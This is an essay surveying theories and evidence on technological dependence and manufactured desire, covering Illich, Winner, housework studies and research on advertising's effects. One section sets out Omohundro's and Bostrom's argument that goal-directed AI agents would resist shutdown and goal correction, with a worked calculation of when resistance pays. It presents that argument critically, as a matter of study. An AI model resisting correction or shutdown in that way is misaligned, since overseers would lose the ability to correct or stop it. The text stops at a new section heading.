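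The 1,600 hours include driving, sitting in traffic, parking and looking for the car afterwards. They also include the hours he works to pay for the car, petrol, tolls, insurance, taxes and fines. People walk three to four miles an hour, so by this reckoning the car is barely faster than walking.

Illich leaves out time spent in hospitals, traffic courts and garages, and watching car commercials. Adding these would make the car slower still. But he gives no source for the 1,600 hours and does not say how they divide between driving and earning. At an average of 25 miles per hour, 7,500 miles takes 300 hours. That leaves 1,300 hours for parking and earning, or 65% of a 2,000-hour working year. Even at 10 miles per hour, 850 hours would remain. Few drivers can have spent that much of their pay on a car, so the total looks too high.

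The method is better than the total. Let *v* be the car's average speed on the road, *c* its cost per mile and *w* the driver's hourly pay. Each mile takes 1/*v* hours to drive and *c*/*w* hours to earn, so the effective speed is

1 ÷ (1/*v* + *c*/*w*).

Suppose a car averages 25 miles per hour and costs 10 cents a mile. Counting the time spent earning that money, the effective speed is about 15 miles per hour for a driver who earns $4 an hour and about 11 for one who earns $2. The second driver's effective speed cannot exceed 20 miles per hour, however fast the car goes, because earning the money for each mile takes three minutes. These figures are invented, but because the formula gives a poorer driver a lower speed in the same car, it supports Illich's complaint about inequality better than his own total does.

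Illich also ignores the purpose of journeys. A car can carry a sick child or a week's shopping, and it may let someone take a better-paid job. On the other hand, he credits the car with every mile driven, although people need to travel some of those miles only because of cars. Suppose that a shop half a mile away, ten minutes on foot, closes because its customers now drive to a larger one four miles away. At 24 miles per hour, the new trip also takes ten minutes. The shopper travels eight times as fast but saves no time, and now has to pay for a car.

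Researchers would have to compare the time people needed to reach shops, work and friends before and after a place filled with cars to find out how common this is. Illich admits that little such research existed, but he still claims that shortage of time began to grow everywhere once some vehicle went faster than 15 miles per hour, a far more precise claim than his evidence allows.

Illich explains more convincingly why the arrangement lasts. In *Tools for Conviviality* he writes, "Many more people are against cars than are against driving them." Each driver considers the pollution from their own car insignificant and does not feel less free at the wheel. A person who gives up driving while others continue bears all the hardship of living in a town built for cars, much as Butler's professor expected people to suffer if they suddenly lost steam power. Illich does not think public ownership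 would help. If the state offered everyone free rapid transport, he says, passengers would be equal but just as dependent.

### Winner on reverse adaptation

The political theorist Langdon Winner pays more attention to desire in *Autonomous Technology* (1977). He uses "reverse adaptation" to mean "the adjustment of human ends to match the character of the available means". As people come to rely on particular equipment, a general desire to get about turns into a desire to own a car, and the need to eat turns into a need for a refrigerator, a stove and a convenient supermarket. This gives them a reason to support whatever keeps the equipment working. Winner says he votes for the whole network of Consolidated Edison, an electricity company, every time he switches on his typewriter.

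In these examples, people keep their original aim and only become more specific about how to achieve it. The aim itself may change when schools rely on machine-marked tests. Winner reports that many American pupils in their last year of high school spent much of their time practising for these tests. An official of the testing organisation said teachers had warned that schools would stop valuing writing if the tests did not require it. That would change what schools value, though a pupil who practised for the test could still care about writing well.

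Winner also argues that large systems come to manage the demand for their own output. Firms control their markets by buying up suppliers or signing long contracts, and they influence the agencies that regulate them. Organisations that have completed one task look for another. After putting men on the moon, for instance, NASA proposed a space shuttle and missions to Mars. Firms use advertising and product design to encourage wants that they are ready to satisfy, and some organisations announce a threat or a shortage that justifies their own expansion. American power companies did both, spending millions to advertise luxury appliances that used a lot of electricity while warning of an energy crisis.

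The power companies are fairly direct evidence that manufactured wants help a system grow, because a household that buys the appliance also buys more electricity. But Winner selected cases that fit his theory, and he acknowledges that people still sometimes choose a purpose first and the means second. He mentions a possible test, measuring how much of the federal budget or of consumer spending fits each description, but does not carry it out.

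Winner does not call the resulting needs false, since a man who says he must have an automatic garage door opener really does feel the need. He objects that the need is not autonomous, because it arose largely from a system that required customers to have it. He expects the reply that needs have always depended on what a society can make, and answers that firms now stimulate them far more deliberately than before. This answer relies on the power of advertising, so Hayek's point that rival firms cannot simply decide what people want also applies here. By contrast, a family whose local shops have closed needs a supermarket regardless of advertising.

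Winner says that he is describing the behaviour of large groups of people who think and act, though he often writes as if a system had wishes of its own. Aircraft firms, for example, needed military contracts, and so did Los Angeles, Seattle and Houston, where many people depended on those firms. Everyone involved could have ordinary reasons to press for a new bomber. Winner develops Ellul's thesis of technical autonomy in this way but rejects Ellul's forecast that the state will end up controlling everything, because he expects the largest organisations to be strong enough to resist it.

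### Housework after the washing machine

Illich and Winner offer few measurements, but researchers have recorded how long Americans spend on housework since the early twentieth century. In *More Work for Mother* (1983), the historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan argued that women were spending as much time on it as their colonial predecessors, despite having machines to do some of the work. According to the University of Pennsylvania's description of the book, the machines mainly replaced work done by men, children and servants, while middle-class women struggled to meet ever higher standards of cleanliness.

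Cowan gives many of the figures in *Less Work For Mother?*, an article in the magazine Invention & Technology. Early studies, most of them small, found that the average American housewife did 50 to 60 hours of unpaid work a week. Half a century later, she had electric appliances but still worked the same hours. Women with full-time jobs did about 35 hours of unpaid work a week.

Laundry took 5.8 hours a week in 1925 and 6.2 in 1964, partly because standards rose. Before washing machines, many housewives put one fresh sheet on the bed each week and moved the old top sheet to the bottom. Once they had machines, they began to change both. Men gave up detachable collars and cuffs, so the whole shirt needed washing, and teenagers changed their underwear every day instead of every weekend. By the 1980s the average housewife was washing about ten times as much laundry, by weight, as her mother had.

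Households had also lost help. Even some poor families had once employed a laundress or sent their washing to a commercial laundry, but both trades collapsed when people bought their own washing machines. The number of servants fell from 98.9 per thousand people in 1900 to 58.0 in 1920, and immigration laws then reduced it further. When a wealthy woman took over her maid's work, some of her extra hours were therefore due to the labour market and the government, regardless of which machine she used.

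The car added a new kind of housework. As more housewives learned to drive, grocers, butchers and bakers stopped delivering, and doctors stopped making house calls. One researcher reported in 1974 that women spent about a full working day each week on the road and in shops, compared with less than two hours in the 1920s. This is close to what Illich described, because a woman who disliked driving could not make the butcher deliver, although she could still keep her old standards for sheets.

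Cowan does not conclude that women would be better off without the machines. She writes that nobody who has washed sheets by hand without hot running water would want to go back to it. She also argues that by removing the drudgery, the machines let women do a full-time job and then the housework without ruining their health.

Later estimates qualify Cowan's finding. Ramey (2009), in *Time Spent in Home Production in the Twentieth-Century United States*, linked old time diaries to modern surveys. She estimates that women of prime working age spent around six fewer hours a week on home production in 1965 than in 1900. This reduction is small for a period that brought electricity and washing machines into most homes, which supports Cowan. But women's time fell by another 12 hours a week between 1965 and 2005, while men's rose by 13 hours over the century.

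Part of the later fall in women's average housework hours may come from women moving into paid work, even if full-time housewives spent as long on housework as before. Cowan reports that the share of married women in the workforce rose from 24.8% in 1950 to 50.1% in 1980. If housewives did 55 hours of housework a week and employed women did 35, the shift alone would lower the average by about five hours.

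The higher standards were also not equally compulsory for everyone, since employed women's families managed with about 20 fewer hours of their housework, whether by buying more services, sharing the work or tolerating more dust. Housewives therefore probably spent some of their hours on things that they or their families wanted but could have done without.

The most recent figures, from WIA Report's *Federal Report Reveals Significant Gender Differences in How Americans Spend Their Day*, show that in 2025 American women spent an average of 2.38 hours a day on household activities and men 1.58, or about 17 and 11 hours a week. These averages cover everyone aged 15 and over and use a narrower definition that leaves out childcare and shopping, so subtracting them from Cowan's 50 to 60 hours would not show how much time machines have saved.

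### Users who changed the machine

Other researchers found people adapting machines to their own purposes. In "The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts" (1984), the sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker studied the early bicycle. Athletic young men liked the high-wheeled model partly because it was fast and dangerous. Many women and older men thought it unsafe, and it was nearly impossible to ride in a long skirt. Makers tried various designs before the lower "safety" bicycle became standard. The air-filled tyre began as a cure for vibration, which racing cyclists did not consider a problem. They laughed at it until riders who used it started winning races, then adopted it for its speed.

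Pinch and Bijker conclude that nobody can say which design works best until people agree on what the design is for, and that different groups may want different things from it. This approach, the social construction of technology, contradicts Ellul's claim that people automatically adopt the most efficient method. But the racing cyclists give Ellul some support. Once a few riders had won on air-filled tyres, their rivals had to adopt them or lose, like Butler's manufacturers with their engines.

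In *America Calling* (1992), the sociologist Claude Fischer describes how American telephone companies at first promoted the telephone for business and practical errands and treated chatting as a misuse of the line. Rural customers chatted anyway, often on lines that several households shared. The companies tried to discourage them, and only later began advertising the telephone as a way to keep in touch with friends and family.

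In this case, the sellers responded to a want they had tried to suppress. Farm families had presumably wanted company before they had telephones, so the telephone gave them a new way to meet an old need. This is strong evidence against the idea that a technology, or the firm that sells it, determines by itself what people will want.

The histories of the bicycle and the rural telephone are much better evidence that users can influence a technology than that they can refuse it once others have organised their lives around it. Cyclists could influence the bicycle while several designs were still on sale and before anyone had built a town around one. Farmers who ignored the telephone companies' advice about how to use the telephone still had telephones. If their neighbours began to arrange visits by phone, a family without one would have missed some of the visits.

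Winner complained that many researchers in this field dismissed autonomous technology as "a now discredited determinism". Gerrie blames this partly on misleading words such as "autonomous", and distinguishes determinism from dependency. He says determinists believe that technology prevents any meaningful ethical judgement of it, while dependency theorists think it makes such judgement harder but leaves some room to resist. The histories of the bicycle and the telephone refute determinism but are compatible with dependency.

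The more people would have to rebuild, the harder it is for them to stop relying on a machine. Illich says that the public already bears the burden of a radical monopoly, and will end it only when people see that ending it would burden them less than keeping it. Ending dependence on cars could mean moving shops, homes and roads, whereas ING's customers might only need to connect a card scanner they already own to a new payment scheme.

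## The separate fear of machines with goals of their own, 1949–2014

In *The Machine Age*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1949) raised the possibility that some machines might try to stop people from giving them up. Cars don't do this, though residents of a town built for them may find it hard to give up driving. Wiener wrote the essay for The New York Times, which asked for changes and never printed it. A researcher found a draft in MIT's archives in 2012, and the newspaper published excerpts the next year with an introduction by the journalist John Markoff, *In 1949, He Imagined an Age of Robots* (2013).

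### Wiener's learning machines

Wiener describes factories with almost no employees, where computers read the gauges and operate the equipment. Engineers could fix the instructions in advance or let the machine revise them based on its results. He warns that machines will do what people ask for, which may not be what people ought to ask for. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a father wishes for money and gets it as compensation for his son's death.

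That danger exists even if a machine obeys perfectly. Wiener also warns that whatever independence people give a learning machine is "a degree of possible defiance of our wishes". In the excerpts, he compares the machine to a genie that will not willingly return to its bottle, but does not otherwise explain why it would defy anyone.

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) uses checkers programs to explain how a machine can act in ways its maker does not understand. The simplest kind gives fixed numerical weights to factors such as pieces gained and mobility, and plays the move with the highest total. A learning program also reviews past games for the weights that best fit the wins rather than the losses. After 10 to 20 hours of play, it could beat its programmer. The programmer had chosen the factors but not the final weights, and might not work out the reason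 for a move until long after the game.

Wiener thinks speed makes this ignorance dangerous. The owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output may go bankrupt, with a warehouse full of bottles he cannot sell, before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. When people cannot step in quickly enough, Wiener says, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". Similarly, a machine that learns from war games whose scoring differs from what the country really wants may win on points while the country is destroyed.

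The bottle factory never resists its owner, who could have switched it off at any time if he had known he needed to. Wiener comes closer to resistance when he compares intelligent machines to Greek slaves who must often have dominated their less intelligent Roman masters. He says the catastrophe Butler foresaw comes nearer as machines improve. But the slaves had wishes of their own, and he does not explain how a machine would get any. He had not yet separated the two fears when he told U.S. News & World Report, in the interview *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, that the danger of computers getting the upper hand was "essentially intellectual laziness", which is a fault in people.

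Arthur Samuel, who had written a checkers program that learned at IBM, replied to Wiener in the journal Science later in 1960. A machine "does not possess a will", he wrote, in a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions derived from these". This is a fair answer to Wiener's comparison with slaves, but not to his example of the bottle factory, which ruins its owner by following his instructions. Samuel also did not consider that a machine might derive subsidiary intentions its programmer would hate, a possibility that became central to the argument half a century later.

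### Joy and the drift into dependence

In *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, recalls being troubled by a passage in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. The book named the passage's author, Theodore Kaczynski, only on the next page. *Searching for Ecoterrorism* (Fleming, 2024) reports that Kaczynski killed three people and injured 23 others with bombs between 1978 and 1995. The passage comes from his manifesto, which draws on Ellul. One of the bombs gravely injured a friend of Joy's, and Joy calls the bombings murderous and criminally insane, but he saw some merit in the reasoning of this one passage.

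Kaczynski assumes that machines will be able to do everything better than people. People then let machines make more and more decisions, simply because the results are better. Eventually the decisions that keep society running become too complex for any person to make. By then people depend on the machines so heavily that "turning them off would amount to suicide". He says he is not suggesting that the machines would "willfully seize power".

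This argument does not require a machine with a will, or even a goal. It closely resembles the argument Butler's professor makes about steam power, but it concerns decisions instead of engines. Its weakness is that it treats "the machines" as a single thing that people must keep or lose all at once. A hospital that distrusts its scheduling program can buy another one, or keep some staff who know how to draw up a rota. People would reach Kaczynski's last stage only if they let all such alternatives lapse, though this can happen one service at a time, as with Singapore's closed counters.

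Kaczynski also considers what would happen if a small elite kept control of the machines. A kindly elite might meet everyone's physical needs, give everyone a wholesome hobby and "treat" anyone who was dissatisfied. He thinks their subjects might be happy but would not be free. In this case, as in *Brave New World*, some people control others by changing what they want, and the machines are only tools.

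Joy found support for Kaczynski's pessimism in the work of the roboticist Hans Moravec, who expected robot industries to compete for matter, energy and space until people could no longer afford to live. Governments might prevent this for a long time by taxing the robots' output. Joy worried most that robots and engineered organisms could copy themselves, so that one accident might spread. Neither danger depends on a machine trying to stop people from switching it off.

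### Why many goals give a reason to resist

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that machines with harmless-looking goals would resist being switched off unless their designers took care to prevent it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Their argument can be put in five steps:

1. A capable agent has a final goal, meaning something it pursues for its own sake, and chooses the actions it expects to serve that goal best.
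2. For most final goals, the agent will achieve more if it keeps running, keeps the same goal and has more resources.
3. The agent therefore has a reason to avoid being switched off, to protect its goal from changes and to acquire resources.
4. If its goal differs from what people want, they will at some point try to switch it off or change the goal.
5. The agent then has a reason to resist them.

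Omohundro's example in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) is a robot built to play chess. Switching it off would end its games, so by the standard of its goal almost anything that keeps it running is better, even if it has no fear of death. It would also try to copy itself onto other computers and take resources from their owners, because it could use these for chess and its goal doesn't account for harm to others.

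A little arithmetic shows when resistance would pay. Let *A* be the amount the agent expects to achieve if it keeps running, *B* the amount if someone switches it off, *p* the chance that resistance succeeds and *c* the cost of trying, measured in the same units. Resistance is worthwhile, by the agent's standard, if

*p*(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

Suppose the robot expects to win 1,000 more games if it stays on and none if it does not. Even with a 2% chance of success, it should resist being switched off whenever trying means giving up fewer than 20 wins. The goal affects this decision only through the difference between *A* and *B*, so many different goals lead to the same behaviour. The argument fails when *p* is tiny, as it is for a weak system, or when the system has nothing to gain from staying on, as may be the case once it has finished its task.

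The same reasoning applies to changing a goal. An agent running Wiener's bottle factory might have the final goal of making as many bottles as possible, while the owner wants it to make only as many as he can sell. The agent expects to make a million bottles a year with its present goal and 600,000 with the new one. It may understand that the new goal would save the owner from bankruptcy, but it judges the change by the number of bottles, so it counts the change as a loss of 400,000 a year. If the error in the goal were smaller, the agent would lose less by accepting the correction and would have less reason to resist. A very capable agent might resist anyway, because it could do so easily.

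Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goal can be. An agent clever enough to outwit its owner therefore might not see that endless bottles are pointless. By intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and an agent could use this skill to calculate the digits of pi forever. The thesis is only that such agents are possible, but Bostrom thinks they would probably be easier to build than agents with human values.

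A modest goal may not help much either. Bostrom considers an agent that wants to make just 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to check that there really are 32, and then check again. Each check is worth less than the one before, but if checking has no downside for the agent and it has nothing better to do, it never has a reason to stop.

Bostrom also warns against trusting an agent because it has behaved well so far. An agent that wants digits of pi may cooperate with people while this produces more digits, and turn on them once it expects to do better without them. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage quoted by the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, Bostrom concluded that "the default outcome of the creation of machine superintelligence is existential catastrophe", meaning human extinction or something comparably bad. That conclusion goes well beyond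 the five steps, which give an agent a reason to resist but do not establish that anyone will build such an agent or that it would win.

### What the argument assumes about agents

The agent must care about results in the world, including future ones, and be able to predict what will happen if someone switches it off. Its goal must also outweigh anything else that guides its behaviour. In his book, Bostrom supposes that programmers could give a superintelligent machine stable, overwhelming final goals, according to Philosophical Disquisitions' *Bostrom on Superintelligence* (2014).

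Omohundro argues that capable systems would turn themselves into agents like this. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could travel in circles, spending money without ending up better off. Economists have proved that an agent can rule out such losses only by acting as if it gave every outcome a score and maximised the average score it expected. Omohundro expects that a system able to rewrite itself would look for such inconsistencies and remove them, unless doing so would sacrifice too much.

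Bostrom is more cautious on a related point, saying that an agent with inconsistent beliefs loses little by keeping them if it does not expect to meet anyone who would exploit them. Even a consistent robot would not necessarily resist being stopped, because it could rank stopping when told to above any number of chess wins. Omohundro allows for this when he says that the drives will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". But designers would have to word the exception carefully, or the robot might obey every order to stop while preventing anyone from giving one.

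The main objection is that systems produced by training need not pursue goals in this way. Training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well, but it does not give the system the goal of maximising its score by every available means. Wiener's checkers program got better at winning, but its weights concerned only pieces and positions, not the programmer or the power switch. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The Fantasies Around Basic AI Drives* (2018) makes a similar point about programs in general. A chess program's goal has meaning only within the set of moves it searches, so more computing power would make it better at chess without giving it any reason to stop anyone unplugging it.

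This is right about ordinary chess programs, but Omohundro's robot is a different kind of system. He defines an intelligent system as one that takes the actions in the world most likely to achieve its goal, and says it makes no difference whether engineers build it from neural networks or anything else. So he assumes the point in dispute. A defender can reply that training a system on long tasks in the real world would reward planning, including planning around obstacles, and might produce something close to Omohundro's agent. That is a question for experiments, and neither side could settle it by argument in 2014.

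### People who will not stop a system and systems that will not let them

The fear of manufactured desires assumes that a system can reshape what people want, while the fear of machines with their own goals generally assumes that people cannot reshape the machine's goals. Ellul's assembly-line workers came to want the job they had once hoped to leave. Bostrom mentions people who decide to have a child although they do not yet care much about children, because they expect to love their own. His artificial agents would usually prevent such changes in themselves, because an agent that acquires a new goal stops working for the old one. He allows some exceptions, as when an agent adopts the goal of keeping its promises so that others will trust it.

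The fears also differ in why the system keeps running. In the first, people no longer want to stop it, because they enjoy what it provides or because life without it has become too hard. This can happen even if the off switch works and the machine has no goals. In the second, people want to stop the system, but it prevents them.

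## What studies of television and advertising found, 1990s–2020s

Researchers can test whether technology gives people new desires because television and advertising have already reached billions of people, but fair comparisons are hard to find. Firms advertise most where they expect people to buy. Conversable Economist's *Brazilian Soap Operas and Fertility Rates* (2012) notes that broadcasters may also reflect changes in society as well as cause them. Several economists have therefore studied cases where accidents of geography or timing brought television to some people and not to others.

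### American towns during the licence freeze

From 1948 to 1952, the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American broadcasting, unexpectedly stopped licensing new television stations. Places that already had a station kept it, and the rest had to wait. During the freeze, retail sales grew 3 to 4% more in counties with television than in counties without it. Cars accounted for a third of the difference, and television advertising raised sales growth only for durable goods.

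Veblen would have expected this, since neighbours can see a new car. But the first stations were mostly in large cities, which may have been growing differently anyway. Television's arrival also coincided with more local road building and more births. Television comedies may have made suburban family life attractive, or people in the expanding suburbs may have needed cars whatever was on television.

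Baker and George (2010), in *The Role of Television in Household Debt*, used the same uneven spread of stations to study borrowing. Households that got television early became more likely to borrow for household goods and more likely to be in debt, but their total non-mortgage debt did not clearly rise. More men also seem to have worked in places with early television. People who want to buy more may plan to work more, and borrow until they can find the extra hours. However, if total debt did not rise, some households may only have changed what they borrowed for.

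### East Germans with and without Western television

Before Germany reunified in 1990, most East Germans could watch West German television. About a tenth could not, because they lived too far from the transmitters or, like the people of Dresden, in a valley where hills blocked the signal. In a survey of young people, 68% of those in the Dresden district said they never watched Western channels, compared with less than 2% in the Cottbus district. East German channels carried no advertising until shortly before reunification.

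*A Tear in the Iron Curtain* (Bursztyn and Cantoni, 2016) compared what East Germans who had been able to receive West German television bought, once Western goods were on sale, with what those who had not been able to receive it bought. It used a national survey of household spending that covered 9,305 East German households in 1993 and 11,794 in 1998. West German advertisers had not targeted East German viewers, who could not have bought the products. This removes the usual worry that firms advertise to people who already want to buy.

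In 1993, households in areas that had received Western television spent 0.8% less in total than households in areas that had not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The estimate is precise enough to make a spending increase of more than about 2% unlikely. Saving and borrowing did not clearly differ either.

The households did differ in what they bought. Those that could have watched West German television in the 1980s spent about 1.5% more on a category of goods for each extra minute of advertising it had received per day. Body-care products had received almost three minutes a day, which works out at 4.4% more spending. By 1998 the effect had nearly disappeared.

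At face value, these results support Hayek more than Galbraith, since years of advertising changed which goods people chose but not how much they spent. But everyone in East Germany could receive Western television by 1990, so the comparison group had three years to catch up before the survey. Some households may also have wanted more but been unable to pay for it. Bursztyn and Cantoni acknowledge that they cannot distinguish these possibilities from no effect at all.

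The finding about the mix of goods has a weakness too, because it disappears if one compares only places where the signal was within 10 decibels of the level at which reception failed. Bursztyn and Cantoni reply that many people just above that level could not watch regularly, so people on either side of it hardly differed in what they had seen. This is reasonable, but it means the result depends on comparing places that were less alike. When Bursztyn and Cantoni allowed for distance from West Germany, the estimate fell only slightly, to about 1.4%, but became less certain.

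### Soap operas and family size in Brazil

Brazilian women had an average of 5.8 children in 1970 and 2.9 in 1991, although the government had no policy of reducing births. Over the same period, the share of households with a television set rose from 8% to 81%. Many of these households watched the evening soap operas, or novelas, made by the network Rede Globo. In 115 novelas from 1965 to 1999, 72% of the main female characters aged 50 or under had no children, and another 21% had only one.

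In *Soap Operas and Fertility* (2008), a draft of their 2012 paper, La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea compared 3,475 areas in Brazil that began to receive Globo's signal in different years. Politicians often gave out broadcasting licences as favours, so the timing depended less on local family life than it might have. Births fell only after the signal arrived.

Between 1980 and 1991, Globo's presence reduced the chance that a woman would give birth in a given year by 0.6 percentage points, or 6% of the average. There was no clear effect for women under 25, but the reduction was 8% of the average for women aged 25 to 34 and 11% for those aged 35 to 44. This suggests that women stopped having children sooner rather than delaying their first. The effect was larger in poorer and less educated households.

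Television explains only a modest part of Brazil's fertility decline. The average number of children per woman fell from 4.4 to 2.9 between 1980 and 1991. A 6% reduction would account for about a sixth of that fall if nobody had received Globo in 1980 and everybody had in 1991. The real share must be smaller because many areas already had the signal in 1980.

La Ferrara and colleagues have some evidence that the novelas themselves led people to have fewer children, rather than just the evenings spent watching television. Parents in areas with the signal were more likely to name children after characters in that year's novelas, and births fell more among women close in age to the main female characters. A rival network that showed imported programmes had no significant effect on births, though its arrival may have made little difference in areas that already had Globo. The American case also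 suggests that content matters, since television's arrival there was associated with more births, at a time when its comedies celebrated family life.

This is some of the best evidence that a technology can change what people want in an important part of their lives. It is indirect, because the census recorded births, not how many children women wanted. It is much weaker evidence of control. The military government had promoted Globo to unite the country, but was more interested in populating remote areas than in family planning. Many novela writers opposed the government and used their plots to spread ideas such as women's independence. It is hard to see how smaller families helped Globo to grow, so the desire for them did not obviously sustain the system that encouraged it.

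### What an advertisement does for one brand

An advertising elasticity is the percentage by which sales rise when advertising rises by 1%. If the elasticity is 0.1, a firm that advertises 10% more sells about 1% more.

Television advertising has little effect on sales of most well-known American groceries and household products. *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability* (Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman, 2021) estimated advertising elasticities for 288 brands, using sales from 12,671 shops between 2010 and 2014. Counting sales up to a year later, the median elasticity was 0.014 and the mean 0.023. At the median, a brand that doubled its advertising would sell about 1% more. Two-thirds of the estimates were not statistically distinguishable from zero.

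A brand with the sample's median figures has $341 million in yearly sales and spends $10.5 million on television advertising. Increasing that advertising by 1% would cost $105,000 and, with an elasticity of 0.014, bring in about $48,000 in extra sales. If the maker keeps 30 cents of each dollar of sales as profit before advertising, it would earn about $14,000 from those sales and lose about $91,000 on the increase. The brand would need an elasticity of about 0.1 to break even.

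In their fuller calculation, Shapiro and colleagues found that more than 80% of brands lost money on a typical week's advertising, given what they spent in other weeks. Only about a third made more money with their whole advertising schedule than they would have with none, though the margins of error allow for a higher share.

Earlier reviews of published studies had put the average elasticity above 0.15, which would make the same campaign profitable. But researchers may have been more likely to publish large effects, and some studies did not account for firms advertising when sales were going to be high anyway. Experiments in the 1980s, which showed different advertisements to randomly chosen cable households, found an average of only 0.05 for established products.

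Because Shapiro and colleagues could not assign advertising at random, they compared sales in the same shops when local viewers saw more or fewer advertisements than usual, adjusting for the season and national month-to-month changes. Firms buy much of their airtime in bulk and well in advance, so some of the variation in advertising is accidental. As a check, they compared neighbouring counties on opposite sides of television market borders and found almost the same median effect.

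Their results apply to brands that most shoppers already know. They may not hold for new products, which buyers may first learn about from advertisements, or for cars, which accounted for much of the extra spending during the American freeze. A design that relies on changes over a year also reveals little about advertising that has kept a brand familiar for decades.

Even so, the results weaken the idea that advertisers can make people want whatever they sell. Shapiro and colleagues suggest that managers overspend on advertising partly because they share an exaggerated belief in its power, and partly because they fear losing their jobs if their campaigns turn out to have failed.

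### Why a weak effect on brands leaves the larger question open

Galbraith cared less about which soap people buy than about whether advertising as a whole makes them want more things. Advertising could have a small effect on each brand whether or not it makes people want more overall.

Suppose 20 brands of a product each sell 100 units, and each campaign raises the advertised brand's sales by one unit. The extra buyer could come from a rival, or the campaign could make people want the product in general, so that all 20 brands sell one more unit.

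| Result | Campaigns take buyers from rivals | Campaigns enlarge the market |
|---|---|---|
| One campaign: effect on the advertised brand | +1 unit (1%) | +1 unit (1%) |
| One campaign: effect on the other 19 brands together | −1 unit | +19 units |
| All 20 brands run a campaign: effect on total sales | none | +400 units (20%) |

A researcher who measured only the advertised brand would get 1% in both markets, so telling them apart requires measuring the campaign's effect on rivals. Shapiro and colleagues estimated this effect for each brand's leading competitor. The typical effect was close to zero, but individual estimates varied widely in both directions, and about four-fifths could not be distinguished from zero. Some campaigns may help rivals while others hurt them. These estimates also do not measure desires that spill over into other products, as when a car advertisement makes a viewer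 want a bigger house.

Whether advertising increases desire in general is harder to test because almost everyone in a rich country sees advertising, leaving no obvious comparison group. If advertising raises the standard of living that people regard as normal, it can also affect those who never see it, through their neighbours, and a study comparing the two groups would miss part of the effect. The method that Shapiro and colleagues used to isolate the effect of each brand's advertising deliberately removes simultaneous nationwide changes, which would include a general rise in desire.

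Spending is also an imperfect measure of desire. A household with a fixed income and no savings cannot buy more in total, however much it wants to. A stronger desire to consume might instead lead to longer working hours, more debt or greater discontent, but each of these has many other causes.

### Advertising, total spending and work

Marattin (2008), in *The Impact of Advertising on Aggregate Consumption*, studied Italy as a whole from 1980 to 2000 and estimated that a 1% rise in advertising increased total consumption by 0.034% in the short term and 0.16% in the long term. By the long-term figure, doubling advertising would raise consumption by about 12%. This effect is more than ten times the median effect that American brands' advertising had on their own sales. Firms probably advertised more when they expected people to spend more, and a simple statistical model did not fully separate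 this from the effect of advertising, though the effects of advertising might add up in this way across an economy.

In *Advertising and Aggregate Consumption*, Molinari and Turino built a model of the American economy and fitted it to quarterly figures from 1976 to 2006. In their model, a household's satisfaction from a good depends on *c* − *B*, where *c* is how much it consumes and *B* is a dissatisfaction that advertising creates. A firm's own advertising raises *B* for its product, so people want more of it. Rivals' advertising lowers *B* by a fraction γ of the same amount. If all firms advertise equally, 1 − γ of the effect remains.

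When γ is 1, campaigns cancel out and only move customers between brands. When γ is 0, they add up fully. Molinari and Turino estimate γ at 0.59, which means that about 41% of the effect survives. They then compare the fitted economy with an identical one that has banned advertising:

| Long-run difference that advertising makes | Estimated model (90% interval) | If campaigns only cancel out |
|---|---|---|
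| Total consumption | +6.8% (0.4 to 17.3) | −1.6% |
| Hours worked | +11.0% (1.6 to 25.3) | +1.0% |

In Molinari and Turino's estimated model, advertising makes people dissatisfied with what they have, so they work longer to buy more. They find that this leaves households worse off in the long run, judged by their tastes either before or after the advertising, because the burden of the extra work outweighs the benefit of the extra goods. If campaigns only cancel each other out, consumption falls slightly, because some people make advertisements instead of other things.

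Molinari and Turino assume that advertising creates dissatisfaction, so their model isn't strong support for Galbraith. The figures only help to determine how much of it cancels out. The intervals are also wide, from almost no extra consumption to a very large amount.

Their estimate of how powerfully advertising works has a further problem. They set it so that profit-maximising firms would spend about as much on advertising as American firms do. If many firms overspend by mistake, as Shapiro and colleagues found for packaged goods, their advertising achieves much less than this spending implies, and the model would exaggerate its effect on both consumption and work. The two studies cover different goods and years, so they conflict only partly, but a reader who accepts the results for brands should trust the larger figures less.

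### Advertising and life satisfaction

If advertising creates desires that people cannot satisfy, it might make them less content even when their spending does not change. In *Advertising as a Major Source of Human Dissatisfaction* (2019), Michel, Sovinsky and colleagues looked for this effect in surveys of roughly a million Europeans in 27 countries over three decades. They found that life satisfaction fell significantly after a country's advertising spending rose. The result held when they controlled for personal and economic circumstances, lasting differences between countries, the year, and the business cycle.

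In their summary for the website VoxEU, Michel and colleagues explain that advertising could raise satisfaction by helping people choose better products, or lower it by stimulating desires they cannot fulfil. A fall in satisfaction suggests that the harm was greater than the benefit.

The million respondents make the evidence look stronger than it is. Everyone surveyed in the same country and year has the same figure for national advertising. The World Database of Happiness entry *Michel et al. (2019)* dates the surveys from 1980 to 2011, so there are at most 864 combinations of country and year to compare. Interviewing more people makes the estimate of each country's average satisfaction more precise but adds no new cases of advertising going up or down.

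The business cycle could also explain a fall in satisfaction after advertising increases. Molinari and Turino show that American advertising rises and falls with the economy and swings more than twice as widely as national output. If European advertising behaves similarly, large increases often come during booms, and people may become less satisfied afterwards because the boom has ended. Adjusting for the business cycle makes this explanation less likely, but may not rule it out if people start to worry about their jobs before the economic figures change.

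Survey respondents rated their satisfaction with their lives on a four-point scale, but were not asked what they wanted or whether they could afford it. Even if advertising caused the decline in satisfaction, it need not have done so by creating desires. Becker and Murphy had explained how an advertisement could make viewers anxious or envious without changing their tastes.

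## Apps designed to form habits, 1998–2026

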